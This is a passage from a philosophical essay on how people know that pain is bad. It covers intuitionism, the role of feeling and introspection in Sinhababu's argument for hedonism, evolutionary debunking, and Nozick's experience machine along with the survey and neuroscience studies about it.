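Nearly everyone who argues about what makes the cook's burn bad assumes that it is bad. They didn't infer this from anything, so it counts as an intuition. This intuition could be a grasp of a property that nobody can define, a feeling of the badness, or just a sorting of the burn with other bad things.

### Grasping what nobody can define

Moore thought that goodness was a simple property like yellow, except that the eyes don't detect it. You can define a horse for someone who has never seen one by listing its parts and how they fit together, but you can't define yellow this way because it has no parts. Moore considered a thing in isolation to find out whether it was good, and readers judge Piotr's nightly hour of pain in much the same way.

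In the preface to *Principia Ethica*, Moore explained that he called a proposition an intuition only because nobody could prove it. He did not claim that people have a special moral sense, and he added that any way of coming to believe a true proposition can also lead people to believe a false one. This modest view leaves him with little to say to somebody who considers Piotr's hour and finds it neither good nor bad. It is also unclear how a brain could respond to a property that science doesn't study. If badness has no effects, readers would have had the same intuition about Piotr whether or not his hour was bad.

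Werner, in *Seeing What's Right and Wrong*, defends a form of intuitionism that relies on perception instead. A well-known example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman makes this appealing, though Harman used it to raise a doubt. If you turn a corner and see some youths set fire to a cat, you can see that it is wrong without having to infer it. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, the best explanation includes a proton that passed through. The best explanation of your horror includes the burning cat and your upbringing, but Harman thought that adding the wrongness explained nothing more. One could reply that the cat's agony helps to explain the horror, and that the badness of the scene is nothing more than the agony. That reply requires badness to be part of the natural world, which Moore denied.

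### Feeling that something is bad

Franz Brentano, a German philosopher who taught in Vienna, gave feeling a larger part in *The Origin of Our Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1889). He held that something is good if it is correct to love it, and bad if it is correct to hate it. He compared love and hate with judgements. People hold some beliefs out of blind habit, while other beliefs are self-evident. Similarly, some people just like the taste of honey, and if another species disliked it, neither would be mistaken. But if a species loved error for its own sake and hated knowledge, we would call it perverse, because we experience our own love of knowledge as correct. Brentano said the same about a species that preferred sadness to joy.

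His student Edmund Husserl compared feeling with perception. A person can judge that a violin has a beautiful tone because a critic said so, but someone who hears the violin and is moved by it is aware of the beauty itself. Husserl thought this difference was like the one between believing that a stove is lit and seeing the flame.

Max Scheler, who developed the idea furthest, held that the intellect is as blind to values as the ear is to colours. He distinguished a feeling that a person is in, such as pain, from the act of feeling something's value. A person can suffer a pain, put up with it or even enjoy it, which are different ways of feeling the same state. Scheler also observed that we can find someone repulsive before we notice anything about them that explains why. He ranked values in four levels, with the pleasant lowest, then health and vitality, then beauty and knowledge, and the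 holy highest. He thought people grasp this ranking when they prefer one value to another, but an atheist who never feels that anything is holy will doubt the ranking.

A recent defence, *Feeling values* (Hammond 2019), starts with students who have to explain why pointless cruelty is wrong. They give some reasons and end with "because it feels that way", which they almost never say about two plus two making four. On Hammond's view, an emotion can be a direct awareness of value that requires no concepts, rather than just a thought with a feeling attached. He rejects the view that being valuable just means being a fitting object of a certain emotion. He also thinks feelings can support general principles. People have to see red and green to know what they are like, but then they can tell, without checking every object, that nothing is both colours all over. Hammond argues that experiencing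 emotions lets people discover similar truths about value.

In *The Phenomenology and Intentionality of Normative-Evaluative Experience*, Bartlett treats pains, itches and moods similarly to emotions. On this account, what such an experience represents depends partly on its positive or negative feel. If so, the cook's pain could already be an awareness of something as bad, without a further emotion about it.

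Feelings can mislead, so anyone who relies on them needs a way to discount some of them. One way might be to treat a feeling as a reason for belief that other evidence can defeat. Fear of a spider, for example, gives someone a reason to think that it is dangerous, until they learn that the species is harmless. Niikawa's argument from awe takes this approach. Its first premise is that awe gives people some justification for believing that its object is sublime, and its last is that nothing defeats this justification in the case of consciousness. The argument depends mostly on the last premise. A possible defeater is that most people don't regard consciousness as sublime, but Niikawa argues that this isn't enough.

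Critics of the comparison with perception point out that we can ask people why they are afraid of a spider, but not why a tomato looks red. A good answer mentions something dangerous about the spider, such as its venom. This suggests that emotions respond to values that people have already noticed in another way. A defender can reply that these reasons only direct attention, as when a friend points out what to listen for in a piece of music. A harder case for the defender is two people who have opposite feelings about the same thing and both experience them as correct. Brentano could say that one of them has mistaken a habit for an insight, but each could say this about the other.

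### Sorting things into good and bad

Psychologists usually mean something less ambitious by intuition. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Haidt argued in 2002 that moral judgement typically begins with a quick feeling of approval or disapproval, without any sense of having weighed evidence, and that slower reasoning often only supplies a justification afterwards. Hammond describes one of the brain-imaging studies they relied on, in which Jorge Moll and colleagues showed people claims such as "The state hung an innocent person" and "Stones are made of water." Areas associated with quick, emotional processing were more active for the moral claims. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the feeling produced the judgement.

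Other experimenters tried to change the feeling. Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, cites studies in which people judged unsavoury actions more harshly when the questionnaire had annoying typography or the room smelled bad. These results are doubtful. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled many experiments on disgust and found a small average effect, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

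The ability to sort things can be inherited, as with a baby's dislike of bitter tastes, or learned, as with an aversion to chicken after vomiting. Neither kind requires understanding what goodness is. Sorting is a form of valuing, and a brain could do it quickly and consistently even if nothing was really good or bad. Professional chick sexers learn to tell male chicks from female ones at a glance, and many can't explain how. Farmers can check the sexers' judgments by waiting for the chicks to grow up, but nobody can check an intuition about Piotr's hour this way.

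### Who has the intuition

When a reader finds Piotr's hour terrible, their brain enters a state that represents the hour as bad. This state makes the reader wince, say "how awful", and reject theories that imply the hour doesn't matter. Nothing inside the brain has to inspect the state for it to have these effects, just as nothing inside a bird has to read its memory of where it buried its food. An inner witness would itself have to recognise badness, so it would need an intuition of its own. The whole person has the intuition, much as they have a memory.

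This account fits sorting best. It fits Moore's view less well, because it is hard to see how a brain state could be about a property that has no effects. But the same difficulty would arise for an inner witness, so adding one would not help Moore's view.

Phenomenologists, philosophers in Husserl's tradition, have a more serious objection. They think values appear to people in feeling, and that a thing can't appear without appearing *to* someone. A sign that reads "Danger" represents danger, but no danger appears to the wall it hangs on. Similarly, nothing appears to Zombie Piotr, although he judges that his hour is awful. On this view, a state with the right content and effects is at most a judgement about value, not an awareness of it.

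If this is right, awareness of value needs a subject, but the subject doesn't have to be a centre. Scheler himself thought that a person exists only in performing their acts, not as a thing behind them. Zahavi's for-me-ness belongs to each experience, and Strawson's thin subject lasts only as long as an experience does. Either could be the "someone" to whom the burn's badness appears.

Some Buddhists would reject even this minimal subject. In *A Buddhist Typology of Inherent Values*, Laish (2017) finds two kinds of value in Buddhist descriptions of experience, one belonging to particular feelings and volitions and the other to the structure of awareness, including awareness that isn't divided into subject and object. The Buddhist path leads to this undivided awareness, free of the emotions and thoughts that cause suffering. If people can feel the value of such a state while they are in it,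 then value can be felt without appearing to anyone. This evidence has the same weakness as the meditators' reports of pure awareness, because people describe the state only afterwards, when there is a subject to judge how good it was.

The objection also assumes that the badness of a burn is separate from the awareness of it. Sprigge (2000), in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?*, considers the idea that intrinsic value exists only in being experienced. On that idea, a painting's beauty is a form of pleasure, and ugliness a form of displeasure. The badness of the cook's burn would then be part of how the burn feels, and wouldn't have to appear to him as a flame does. Asking to whom it appears would be the same as asking whether a pain needs an owner.

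### The argument from introspection

If the badness of pain is part of how pain feels, people may know it more securely than they know any other value. Seager argues in *Consciousness, value and functionalism* that conscious states have a subjective side that directly reveals their value. By contrast, the claim that diversity is intrinsically valuable seems to have no support unless some conscious being appreciates the diversity.

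Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, turns this thought into an argument for hedonism. With the steps slightly rearranged, it is this:

1. When people disagree about a basic moral question, at least one of them is wrong.
2. People disagree about many basic moral questions, so many moral beliefs are false.
3. If many beliefs about a subject are false, we should keep only those that come from a reliable process.
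4. Introspection is a reliable way to find out what our experiences are like.
5. By introspection we find that pleasure is good and pain is bad.
6. No other reliable process can give us moral beliefs to start from.
7. So we should give up all our moral beliefs except that pleasure is good, that pain is bad, and whatever follows from these.

Premise 1 assumes that moral questions have objective answers. Sinhababu sets aside the view that moral claims only express attitudes, which would allow two people to disagree without either being mistaken.

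To support premise 2, Sinhababu cites the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu adds that many societies have thought genocide permissible or even required. One could object that people mostly share basic values and disagree about the facts. He replies that the factual beliefs are often excuses. For example, someone who already thinks that men should rule women will readily believe that women are less rational.

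In premise 3, the reliability of a process is the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. Suppose that 60 of 100 societies approve of a practice and 40 condemn it. At least 40 societies are wrong, so if the same process produced all their beliefs, it was at most 60% reliable on this question. Sinhababu admits that he can't say exactly how much disagreement is too much, but even a process that was 60% reliable would be a poor basis for deciding whether to execute someone.

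Premise 4 is about what an experience is like, not what caused it. A person can be right about how a dream feels even though nothing in the dream is real. For premise 5, Sinhababu says that anyone who attends to a pleasure notices that it is good, just as anyone who attends to what it is like to see a lemon notices that the yellow experience is bright. When he occasionally doubts this, having something tasty to eat or drink convinces him again. He compares trusting introspection about value to Galileo trusting his telescope about Jupiter's moons. Galileo had reason to trust it because it had been accurate about distant things on earth.

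Premise 6 is directed at Brentano and Scheler, among others. Sinhababu agrees that emotions represent values, and that feeling guilty about an action is perceiving it as wrong. But he thinks these perceptions are unreliable. For example, somebody with a conservative upbringing may feel guilty about sex and conclude that the pleasure of it is bad. On his view, the guilt has obscured what they would otherwise have learned by introspection.

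Premise 5 is the weakest. Astronomers could check the telescope by predicting where Jupiter's moons would be the next night, but nobody can make a similar prediction about goodness. Introspection has proved reliable about brightness and loudness, but whether it can also detect values is the point in dispute. "Good" may also mean something different in "this feels good" and "this is good". Sinhababu sees this problem, but his answer depends on a theory that *The epistemic argument for hedonism* only sketches. On this theory, moral feelings such as hope represent pleasure by being pleasant themselves, much as a person's sadness for a friend represents the friend's sadness.

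In *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism*, Rawlette (2008) tries to close this gap by definition. She holds that all positive experiences share a quality that people can describe accurately only as goodness. In *Precis of The Feeling of Value*, she imagines a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain, and the scientist can find no words for them except "good" and "bad". Rawlette concludes that intrinsic goodness just *is* the quality the scientist calls "good", and that without it nobody would know what "intrinsically good" meant.

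Moore's open question is an objection to this view. Rawlette replies that "not everything pleasant is good" makes sense only because "good" can also mean useful, or good all things considered. She thinks "pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way" makes no sense. She may be right, but that sentence is the wrong test, because a Stoic would say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically neither good nor bad, which seems intelligible even if it is false.

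In *Hedonic value*, Rachels (1998) makes the safer claim that severe pain gives the person who feels it evidence that the pain is bad in *some* way. What kind of badness it has is a further question.

### From my pain to anyone's

Introspection could support three increasingly strong claims about the cook's pain: that it seems bad, that it is bad for the cook, and that it is bad simpliciter, not just bad for someone. Hedonists such as Sinhababu and Rawlette need the third claim because they think everyone has a reason to prevent the pain.

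Sinhababu argues that if the waiter has exactly the same experience as the cook, the two experiences must have the same intrinsic properties. So if the cook's pain is bad, the waiter's is too. But if the cook has found only that his pain is bad for him, the argument shows only that the waiter's pain is bad for the waiter, and an egoist can agree with that.

Rawlette offers three reasons for the stronger claim. One is that when she is in pain, she feels that anyone who can help ought to. Another is that the feeling of badness doesn't refer to any particular person who should act. The third is that no separate subject links the moments of a life, so if pain gives the sufferer a reason to act, it gives everyone one. This is close to Śāntideva's argument, and someone could again conclude that pain gives nobody a reason to act.

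The feeling that others ought to help may come from wanting help, not from the pain itself. The point about reference proves less than Rawlette needs. A person who says "It's raining" doesn't mention a place, but it doesn't follow that it is raining everywhere. Similarly, a pain could feel simply bad and still be bad only for the person who has it. And if Metzinger is right that suffering always includes a model of oneself, the experience does refer to somebody.

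### Mistakes about experience

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2008 that people are surprisingly bad at introspection. Many think they see most of the scene in front of them clearly. But if they keep looking straight ahead while somebody holds a playing card near the edge of their vision, they can't tell its suit. They were wrong about their own experience even though they hadn't been careless.

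Sinhababu replies that such mistakes often come from reasoning about what an experience must be like rather than attending to it. He also notes that even Schwitzgebel accepts that people can reliably tell whether they are in serious pain. But Sinhababu's argument requires more than this. The cook can be certain that he is in pain without being certain that badness is one of the pain's properties, just as he can be certain that he sees a card without knowing how much of it he sees clearly.

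People who introspect carefully also disagree about value. Some report that pleasure seems good only as a relief from craving, and that a calm state without pleasure lacks nothing. Hedonists can't easily dismiss this, because premise 3 is that we should distrust beliefs that people disagree about a lot. There is much less disagreement about agony. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the claim that severe pain seems bad, and it gives little reason to doubt that such pain is bad for the sufferer. It gives more reason to doubt that pleasure is good, or that anyone has observed badness simpliciter.

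### What evolution would have done anyway

Natural selection would have made burns seem bad whether or not they were, because animals that didn't mind burns would have been injured more often and left fewer descendants. The philosopher Sharon Street raised this problem for all objective values in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Evolution has greatly influenced what people value. If its influence had nothing to do with objective values, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's judgements were mostly right. She compares this with setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If natural selection instead favoured ancestors who could detect objective values, people's judgements could be right without coincidence. Street thinks this explanation is bad science, because it is simpler to say that certain judgements led people to do things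 that helped them survive.

Sinhababu answers that the belief in pleasure's goodness is a by-product. Creatures needed to know what their experiences were like in order to perceive the world, so they evolved reliable introspection, which then happened to reveal a value. This explanation might work for a value if believing in it had no evolutionary advantage of its own. But the impression that pain is bad has an obvious advantage, because it gets animals to avoid injury, and it would do this equally well if it were false.

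A better reply is that evolution determined which events feel bad, but not whether feeling bad is bad. If burns had helped our ancestors survive, they might have felt delightful, and then they would not have been intrinsically bad. On this reply, Street has explained only why burns are painful. The reply assumes that any experience that feels bad is bad, so it can't also be used to prove that.

Street denies that pain is bad independently of how creatures respond to it. She suggests that pain is a sensation that a creature takes, without reflecting, as a reason to avoid or stop it. Korsgaard similarly argues that pain is less horrible for someone who stops fighting it, which is why it helps to lie down. Rawlette replies that the badness of a pain, which morphine can remove, is itself a feeling. It can't just be a plan to avoid something, because newborn babies seem to feel pain and can't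 make plans.

Rawlette also describes the work of Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated people with leprosy. The disease had left his patients unable to feel pain in their hands and feet, so he made gloves and socks with sensors that warned them when they were injuring themselves. The patients ignored the warnings. Brand's team then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, and the patients switched the system off. Rawlette infers that the brain needs a signal that people both feel and can't help minding, and that pain meets this need because it is intrinsically bad. Street could accept all of this except the claim that pain is intrinsically bad. The patients' behaviour shows that they minded the pain, and on her view it was bad because they minded it.

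Street can therefore keep her objection and still agree that pain seems bad and that it is bad for anyone who minds it. But if pain's badness depends on the sufferer's own response, the waiter needs some further reason to care about the cook's pain.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think there is such a reason and that evolution can't explain it away. They argue that caring as much about a stranger's good as about one's own would have put our ancestors at a disadvantage, so natural selection can't be why people believe they should. But the belief may still be an indirect result of evolved abilities, such as sympathy for relatives combined with a general skill at reasoning. And even a belief that evolution doesn't explain could be false. In any case, de Lazari-Radek and Singer base this belief on reason, not introspection, so hedonists who accept their argument have to give up premise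 6.

### When introspection misrepresents pain

Kammerer points out that illusionists can't use the argument from introspection. People who think introspection shows the whole nature of pain can say it also shows that pain is bad, and people who think it is merely reliable can still trust it on this point, as Sinhababu does. But illusionists think introspection is systematically wrong about what pain is like, so they have no obvious reason to trust it about pain's badness. They can say that almost everyone has the intuition that pain is bad, but Kammerer notes that people now regard many once-widespread moral intuitions as completely wrong.

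Kammerer considers other ways in which an illusionist might know that pain is bad. Other people could tell them, but those people probably learned it by introspection. Illusionists could think hard about the physical state they call pain, but it isn't clear how that would show them its value, and on this account nobody could know that pain was bad until neuroscientists had finished describing it. Finally, a person who sees the cook clutching his hand may grasp directly, through empathy, that something bad is happening, and might do the same with Zombie Piotr. Kammerer thinks this idea needs more work, since people can also feel empathy for inanimate objects.

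An illusionist could argue that introspection is partly reliable. A folder on a computer screen misrepresents what is inside the machine, but it is still a good guide to which files are there. Similarly, introspection could be wrong about what pain is like but right about whether the cook has a pain or an itch. It might also be right that he wants the pain to stop. If frustrating that desire is bad for him, the illusionist can conclude that his pain is bad for him. But this conclusion depends on a theory about desires, because introspection alone supports only the claim that pain seems bad.

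Zombie Piotr is also a problem for those who reject illusionism and believe in felt pain. He judges that his hour is intrinsically bad as confidently as Piotr does, and if he read Sinhababu's argument he would agree that introspection had shown him this. He feels nothing, so a feeling can't be what makes him say so, and Piotr's brain produces the same words in the same way. A believer in felt pain can answer that Piotr's judgement is better justified because Piotr is directly aware of the pain he is judging, but neither man could demonstrate this difference to the other.

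## Whether an experience must be in touch with reality to have its full value

A cook can know by introspection how an evening felt, but not whether it happened. Suppose he delights in a full dining room and the noise of people enjoying his food, and then wakes up. Many philosophers think the dreamed evening is worth less to him than a real one that felt the same. Hedonists think it is worth just as much, apart from any disappointment on waking.

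### The experience machine

The best-known argument against the hedonists is in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined neuropsychologists who can make people think and feel that they are writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank with electrodes in their brains. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and in the tank they believe everything is really happening. Everybody else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. If nothing matters to people except how their lives feel from the inside, they should plug in.

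Nozick thought people would refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no fact about whether someone who had spent years in the machine was brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine would confine them to a world that human beings made up, without contact with any deeper reality.

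Nozick then imagined machines that fill some of these gaps. A transformation machine turns people into whoever they would like to be, and a result machine produces whatever results they would have produced in the world. He still found them disturbing, because they would live people's lives for them.

Nozick argued in 1989 that people who refuse the experience machine must want more than to feel connected to reality, because the machine could provide that feeling too. He also described a man whose friends secretly laugh at his art, whose partner has affairs and whose children detest him, though he never finds out. Few parents would wish this life on a child, however happy it felt. The man enjoys his family's apparent love because he believes it is real, and he wants it to be real.

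### A difference nobody can feel

The cook's real evening and a copy of it in the machine would feel exactly the same. However carefully he attends to the real one, he will find nothing in it that he wouldn't also find in the copy. Only the real evening is in contact with a dining room, so he can't find that contact by attending to the experience. It is a relation between the experience and the world, and he can't detect it from the experience alone, just as a doctor can't discover that a man is an uncle by examining his body.

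A central observer in the cook's brain couldn't tell whether his customers exist either, because the evening would appear the same to it whether they were real or simulated. To find out, the cook would have to investigate the customers, and a perfect machine would simulate that investigation too.

Disjunctivists about perception would object that contact with reality is part of the experience. They hold that seeing a stove and hallucinating one are different kinds of experience, even when the person can't tell them apart, because the stove itself is part of the seeing. On this view, experientialists could agree with Nozick that the real evening is better, since the two evenings are different experiences, although the cook couldn't discover the difference by introspection.

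So introspection can't settle whether contact with reality has value. Sinhababu would take this as a reason to stop believing that it does, because he thinks introspection is the only reliable source of basic moral beliefs. Others can reply that introspection is a poor way to learn about the value of a relation.

### What people choose

Nozick relied on his readers' reactions, but later researchers ran surveys. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's story to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 84% preferred reality. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 77% said they would stay out of the machine and 13% said they would go in.

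These answers might reflect caution rather than a love of reality. People often prefer things to stay as they are even without a good reason, which psychologists call status quo bias. In an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argued that this bias best explains why people refuse to plug in.

Felipe De Brigard tested the idea in 2010 with a story in which life in an experience machine is the status quo. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man in sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday and explains that there has been a mistake and your brain has been in such a machine all your life. He asks whether you would like to unplug.

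De Brigard gave 72 American undergraduates one of three versions of a story in which they were living in an experience machine, with 24 students per version. When the story said nothing about their life outside, 54% chose to leave. When it said they were really inmates of a maximum security prison, 13% did, and when it said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports only the 13%, which makes people seem far less interested in reality than they were in the other versions. The groups were also small enough that sampling error alone could put the 54% (13 of 24 students) anywhere from about 35% to 72% among similar students.

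The Monaco version is the most revealing, because half the students stayed even though contact with reality and an enviable life both favoured leaving. Something else must have kept them there. De Brigard thinks it was attachment to the life they knew. Basil Smith suggested in 2011 that it was attachment to particular people and places, which can be rational. When Smith emphasised that people would have to start their lives again, 71% of a more varied sample from two countries chose to stay.

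Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that status quo bias favours the machine in the reversed story. Weijers therefore asked students to choose between the machine and reality for a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in each without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris won't remember the choice, the machine always works, and the students had to ignore any effects on his family or society. Of 77 students, 55% chose the machine.

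Weijers also tested the changes separately. Removing distractions from Nozick's story raised the share who chose the machine by 16 percentage points. Choosing for a stranger raised it by 12 more, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality by another 12. In an earlier version, where Boris would really make his own decisions inside the machine and not just feel as if he did, 60% chose it.

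This is good evidence that biases and distractions explain many of the refusals. It doesn't show that people think contact with reality is worthless, because the students knew that life in the machine was "vastly more enjoyable". Suppose a student thinks contact is worth 20 units to Boris and the machine offers 50 extra units of pleasure. She will choose the machine, but if both lives were equally pleasant, she would choose reality.

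Rowland told 81 people on a website for paid online tasks that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality, and 73 of them chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards as a severe flaw. But he did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Indifferent people would also have split roughly evenly between the two boxes.

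A more serious objection is what Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem. Reality costs nothing in Rowland's story, so even someone who is nearly sure that hedonism is true has a reason to take it. Suppose she is 95% sure, and thinks that if she is wrong, contact is worth 20 units. Its expected value to her is:

0.05 × 20 = 1

So she will choose reality when she loses no pleasure by it, but she would give it up for 2 units of pleasure. In Kriegel's version, choosing reality means giving up a little pleasure. God offers you a machine that would reproduce the rest of your life exactly, except that a disappointing strawberry you would have eaten at 70 will taste amazing. Kriegel says that most people decline. But one strawberry adds so little pleasure that a slight doubt about hedonism is enough to justify declining.

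In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, only 29% of participants would enter an experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them the pleasant experiences. This suggests that tanks and electrodes put some people off. It is weaker evidence about whether people value contact with reality, because the pill changes how people feel without replacing the world they perceive, so someone who took it would still be talking to real friends.

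In 2021, Katherine Inglis asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces pure pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought we should want this future. But the others may have rejected it partly because it seemed boring or degrading, and not only because it lacked contact with reality.

Other researchers have asked people to judge how well somebody's life is going, rather than to make a choice. In a study by Dan Haybron that *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* describes, people read about a man who thinks his life is going well when it is going catastrophically. They said that he was happy but lacked well-being. More recently, Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that even judgments about whether someone was "doing well" or had a "good life" depended far more on the person's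 state of mind than on their circumstances. This weakens the claim that common sense firmly supports Nozick, though circumstances could still matter somewhat.

### Explaining the refusal away

Even if most people would choose reality, that wouldn't prove that reality is good for people, just as the fact that most people want money doesn't prove that money is good for its own sake. Nozick's supporters do better to argue that the value of contact with reality best explains the majority's choice. Hedonists reply that they have better explanations.

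One explanation for the refusals is that people misread the story. Among Weijers's students who refused Nozick's machine, 34% gave reasons that ignored the story's terms, for example that the machine might break down. He thought another 10% had overactive imaginations, although some of these only said that the machine was unnatural, which is close to one of Nozick's own reasons. Without both groups, about 37 of the 66 refusals remain. Only 13 students chose the machine, so most of the remaining students still refused it, even if we assume that none of those 13 misread anything.

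Philosophical training doesn't seem to prevent such mistakes. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) found them in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. One philosopher, for example, refused to enter the machine because his girlfriend would be sad. Some participants who refused to enter it themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

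Matthew Silverstein argues instead that people want contact with reality because pleasure has shaped all their desires. Believing the truth usually leads to more pleasure than believing falsehoods, so people come to want the truth even when it won't bring them more pleasure. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* argues against making pleasure the only motive, using Berridge's evidence that wanting and liking are separate in the brain. Silverstein could accept that evidence and still say that pleasure originally produced the wanting. But a desire's origin doesn't determine its object. For example, a child who learns to read in order to get sweets may grow up to love novels for their own sake.

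Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements interfere with our intuitions about these cases. A real scientist helps other people, which someone having the same experiences in a machine does not, and readers may confuse being a better person with being better off. This explanation is plausible for the scientist but less so for Nozick's deceived man, because his friends' laughter doesn't make his art any less useful to the world.

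If people refuse to plug in because of bias, as these explanations suggest, their refusals are poor evidence that contact with reality matters. That weakens the case against hedonism but gives no reason to accept hedonism. Nozick asked readers who would plug in to check whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they changed their minds only because they already believed that experiences were all that mattered.

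### Kinds of contact

The surveys also share the problem that "contact with reality" can mean several things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates four questions about anyone in a machine: whether there are other conscious people in the simulated world, how wrong the person is about that world, how wrong they are about the world outside, and whether they know they are in a machine. De Brigard's story didn't say whether the students' friends were other people in tanks or just pictures, and this would surely affect how many students wanted to leave.

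Being in a simulation doesn't by itself make someone wrong about everyday things. If a person in a lifelong simulation believes there is milk in the fridge, the belief may be true, because "milk" may refer to simulated milk. So Carlsmith imagines a physicist whose machine feeds her data that are false even about the simulated world. It shows her eclipses that the simulation's own laws wouldn't produce and makes her reason badly without noticing, so she feels all the excitement of discovery without discovering anything.

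In Carlsmith's preferred test, you have always lived alone in such a machine, and leaving would make your life slightly less pleasant. He would usually leave. He thinks people may care about contact with reality for its own sake but don't have to. If a friend didn't care about it, he would be glad for them to plug in.

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that virtual worlds can be real enough for a good life. He holds that virtual objects are real objects made of digital information, which can affect one another and the people who use them. Conversations in a virtual world and friendships that begin there are real, although a virtual kitten is not a real kitten. People in most virtual worlds decide what to do as they go along, whereas customers of Nozick's experience machine choose their programme in advance. Chalmers can answer the complaint that virtual worlds are man-made by pointing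 out that cities are man-made too.

| | Other conscious people | True beliefs about immediate surroundings | Knows what kind of world it is | Makes own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | No | Disputed | No | No |
| The same illusion for everyone | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Nozick's deceived man | Yes, but they deceive him | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| A virtual world that friends enter knowingly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

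Nozick thought that a machine giving everyone the same illusion might be less objectionable, but still objectionable. The virtual world in the bottom row of the table has none of the listed faults, and it is hard to see what is wrong with it except that the food isn't real. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, cites the virtual world Second Life, whose users find meaning in simulated experiences. But these users know they are in a virtual world, and the people they meet there are real. Their satisfaction suggests that people can do without physical surroundings more easily than philosophers expected, but it doesn't suggest that they can do without contact with reality.

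### Telling real from imagined

People usually know whether they are seeing a stove or picturing one. This is puzzling if contact with reality isn't part of how an experience feels, and more so if no observer in the brain compares the experience with the world. People can tell because real and imagined things normally differ in ways that a mechanism can detect.

In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used the term reality monitoring for the process of distinguishing memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and details of place and time, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the effort of imagining them. A brain can use these differences to tell the two apart, but it will sometimes make mistakes.

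Perception has a similar problem, because seeing and imagining use many of the same brain areas. In 1910 the psychologist Cheves Perky asked people to imagine objects, such as a banana, on a screen while she secretly projected a faint picture of the object there. They mistook the picture for something they were imagining.

In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025) studied how the brain tells the two apart. They scanned the brains of 26 people who were trying to detect a faint pattern in visual noise, which was present half the time. As they looked, the participants imagined either the same pattern or a different one, and rated how vivid their mental image was. When they vividly imagined the pattern they were looking for, they were more likely to report that it was on the screen, even when the screen showed only noise.

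The scans suggest why. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, is usually weaker when people imagine a pattern than when they see one. When this activity was strong, participants tended to say the pattern was real, whether or not it was. Activity in the anterior insula, towards the front of the brain, also rose when they judged a pattern real, even when they were mistaken. Dijkstra and her colleagues propose that the brain combines signals from the eyes and the imagination, and treats the result as real if it is strong enough.

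A check on signal strength doesn't need an overseer. A vending machine can reject coins that are too light without understanding what a counterfeit is, but it accepts a counterfeit of the right weight. The experiences in Nozick's machine would pass the brain's check in the same way, because the electrodes could make the signals as strong as necessary. Dreams pass it on most nights. The brain tracks contact with reality only as long as strong signals usually come from the world.

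The experiment's brain scans can't establish that the fusiform activity caused the judgements, and a faint pattern is much simpler than a dining room. Someone who is thinking about a pattern might also be readier to report one, without mistaking a mental image for something they saw. The link with vividness is evidence against this explanation, though a person in a generous mood might give higher vividness ratings and also report more patterns.

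### When the real world feels unreal

In derealisation, people perceive their surroundings accurately, but the surroundings seem unreal. They describe the world as dreamlike or flat, or as if seen through glass. It can happen briefly after exhaustion or a fright, and for some people it lasts for years. A person with derealisation can cook a meal, avoid the hot stove and explain that the kitchen is real, even though it feels unreal to them.

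Accurate perception can lack a feeling of reality, as it does in derealisation. Nozick's machine would produce that feeling without contact with reality. The feeling can also conflict with a person's judgement about what is real. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have lost some of their sight, may see detailed figures that aren't there, and usually learn to recognise them as hallucinations however solid they look.

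Derealisation also suggests that the signal in Dijkstra's experiment doesn't fully explain why things feel real. People who have it don't confuse the kitchen with something they are imagining, and they see its colours and edges normally. They may lack an emotional response to what they see. In studies of depersonalisation, a closely related condition in which people feel detached from themselves, patients have shown weaker bodily reactions to unpleasant pictures and less activity in the insula. The samples were small, and the numbness could be an effect of the condition rather than its cause.

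Derealisation is often very distressing, so the feeling of contact with reality matters to how good a life feels. A hedonist can say that only the feeling matters, and that a machine which supplied it would simply benefit the patient. Nozick's supporters would say that the patient wants to feel at home in the real world, and that a more convincing unreal world is a poor substitute.

### Why contact should matter

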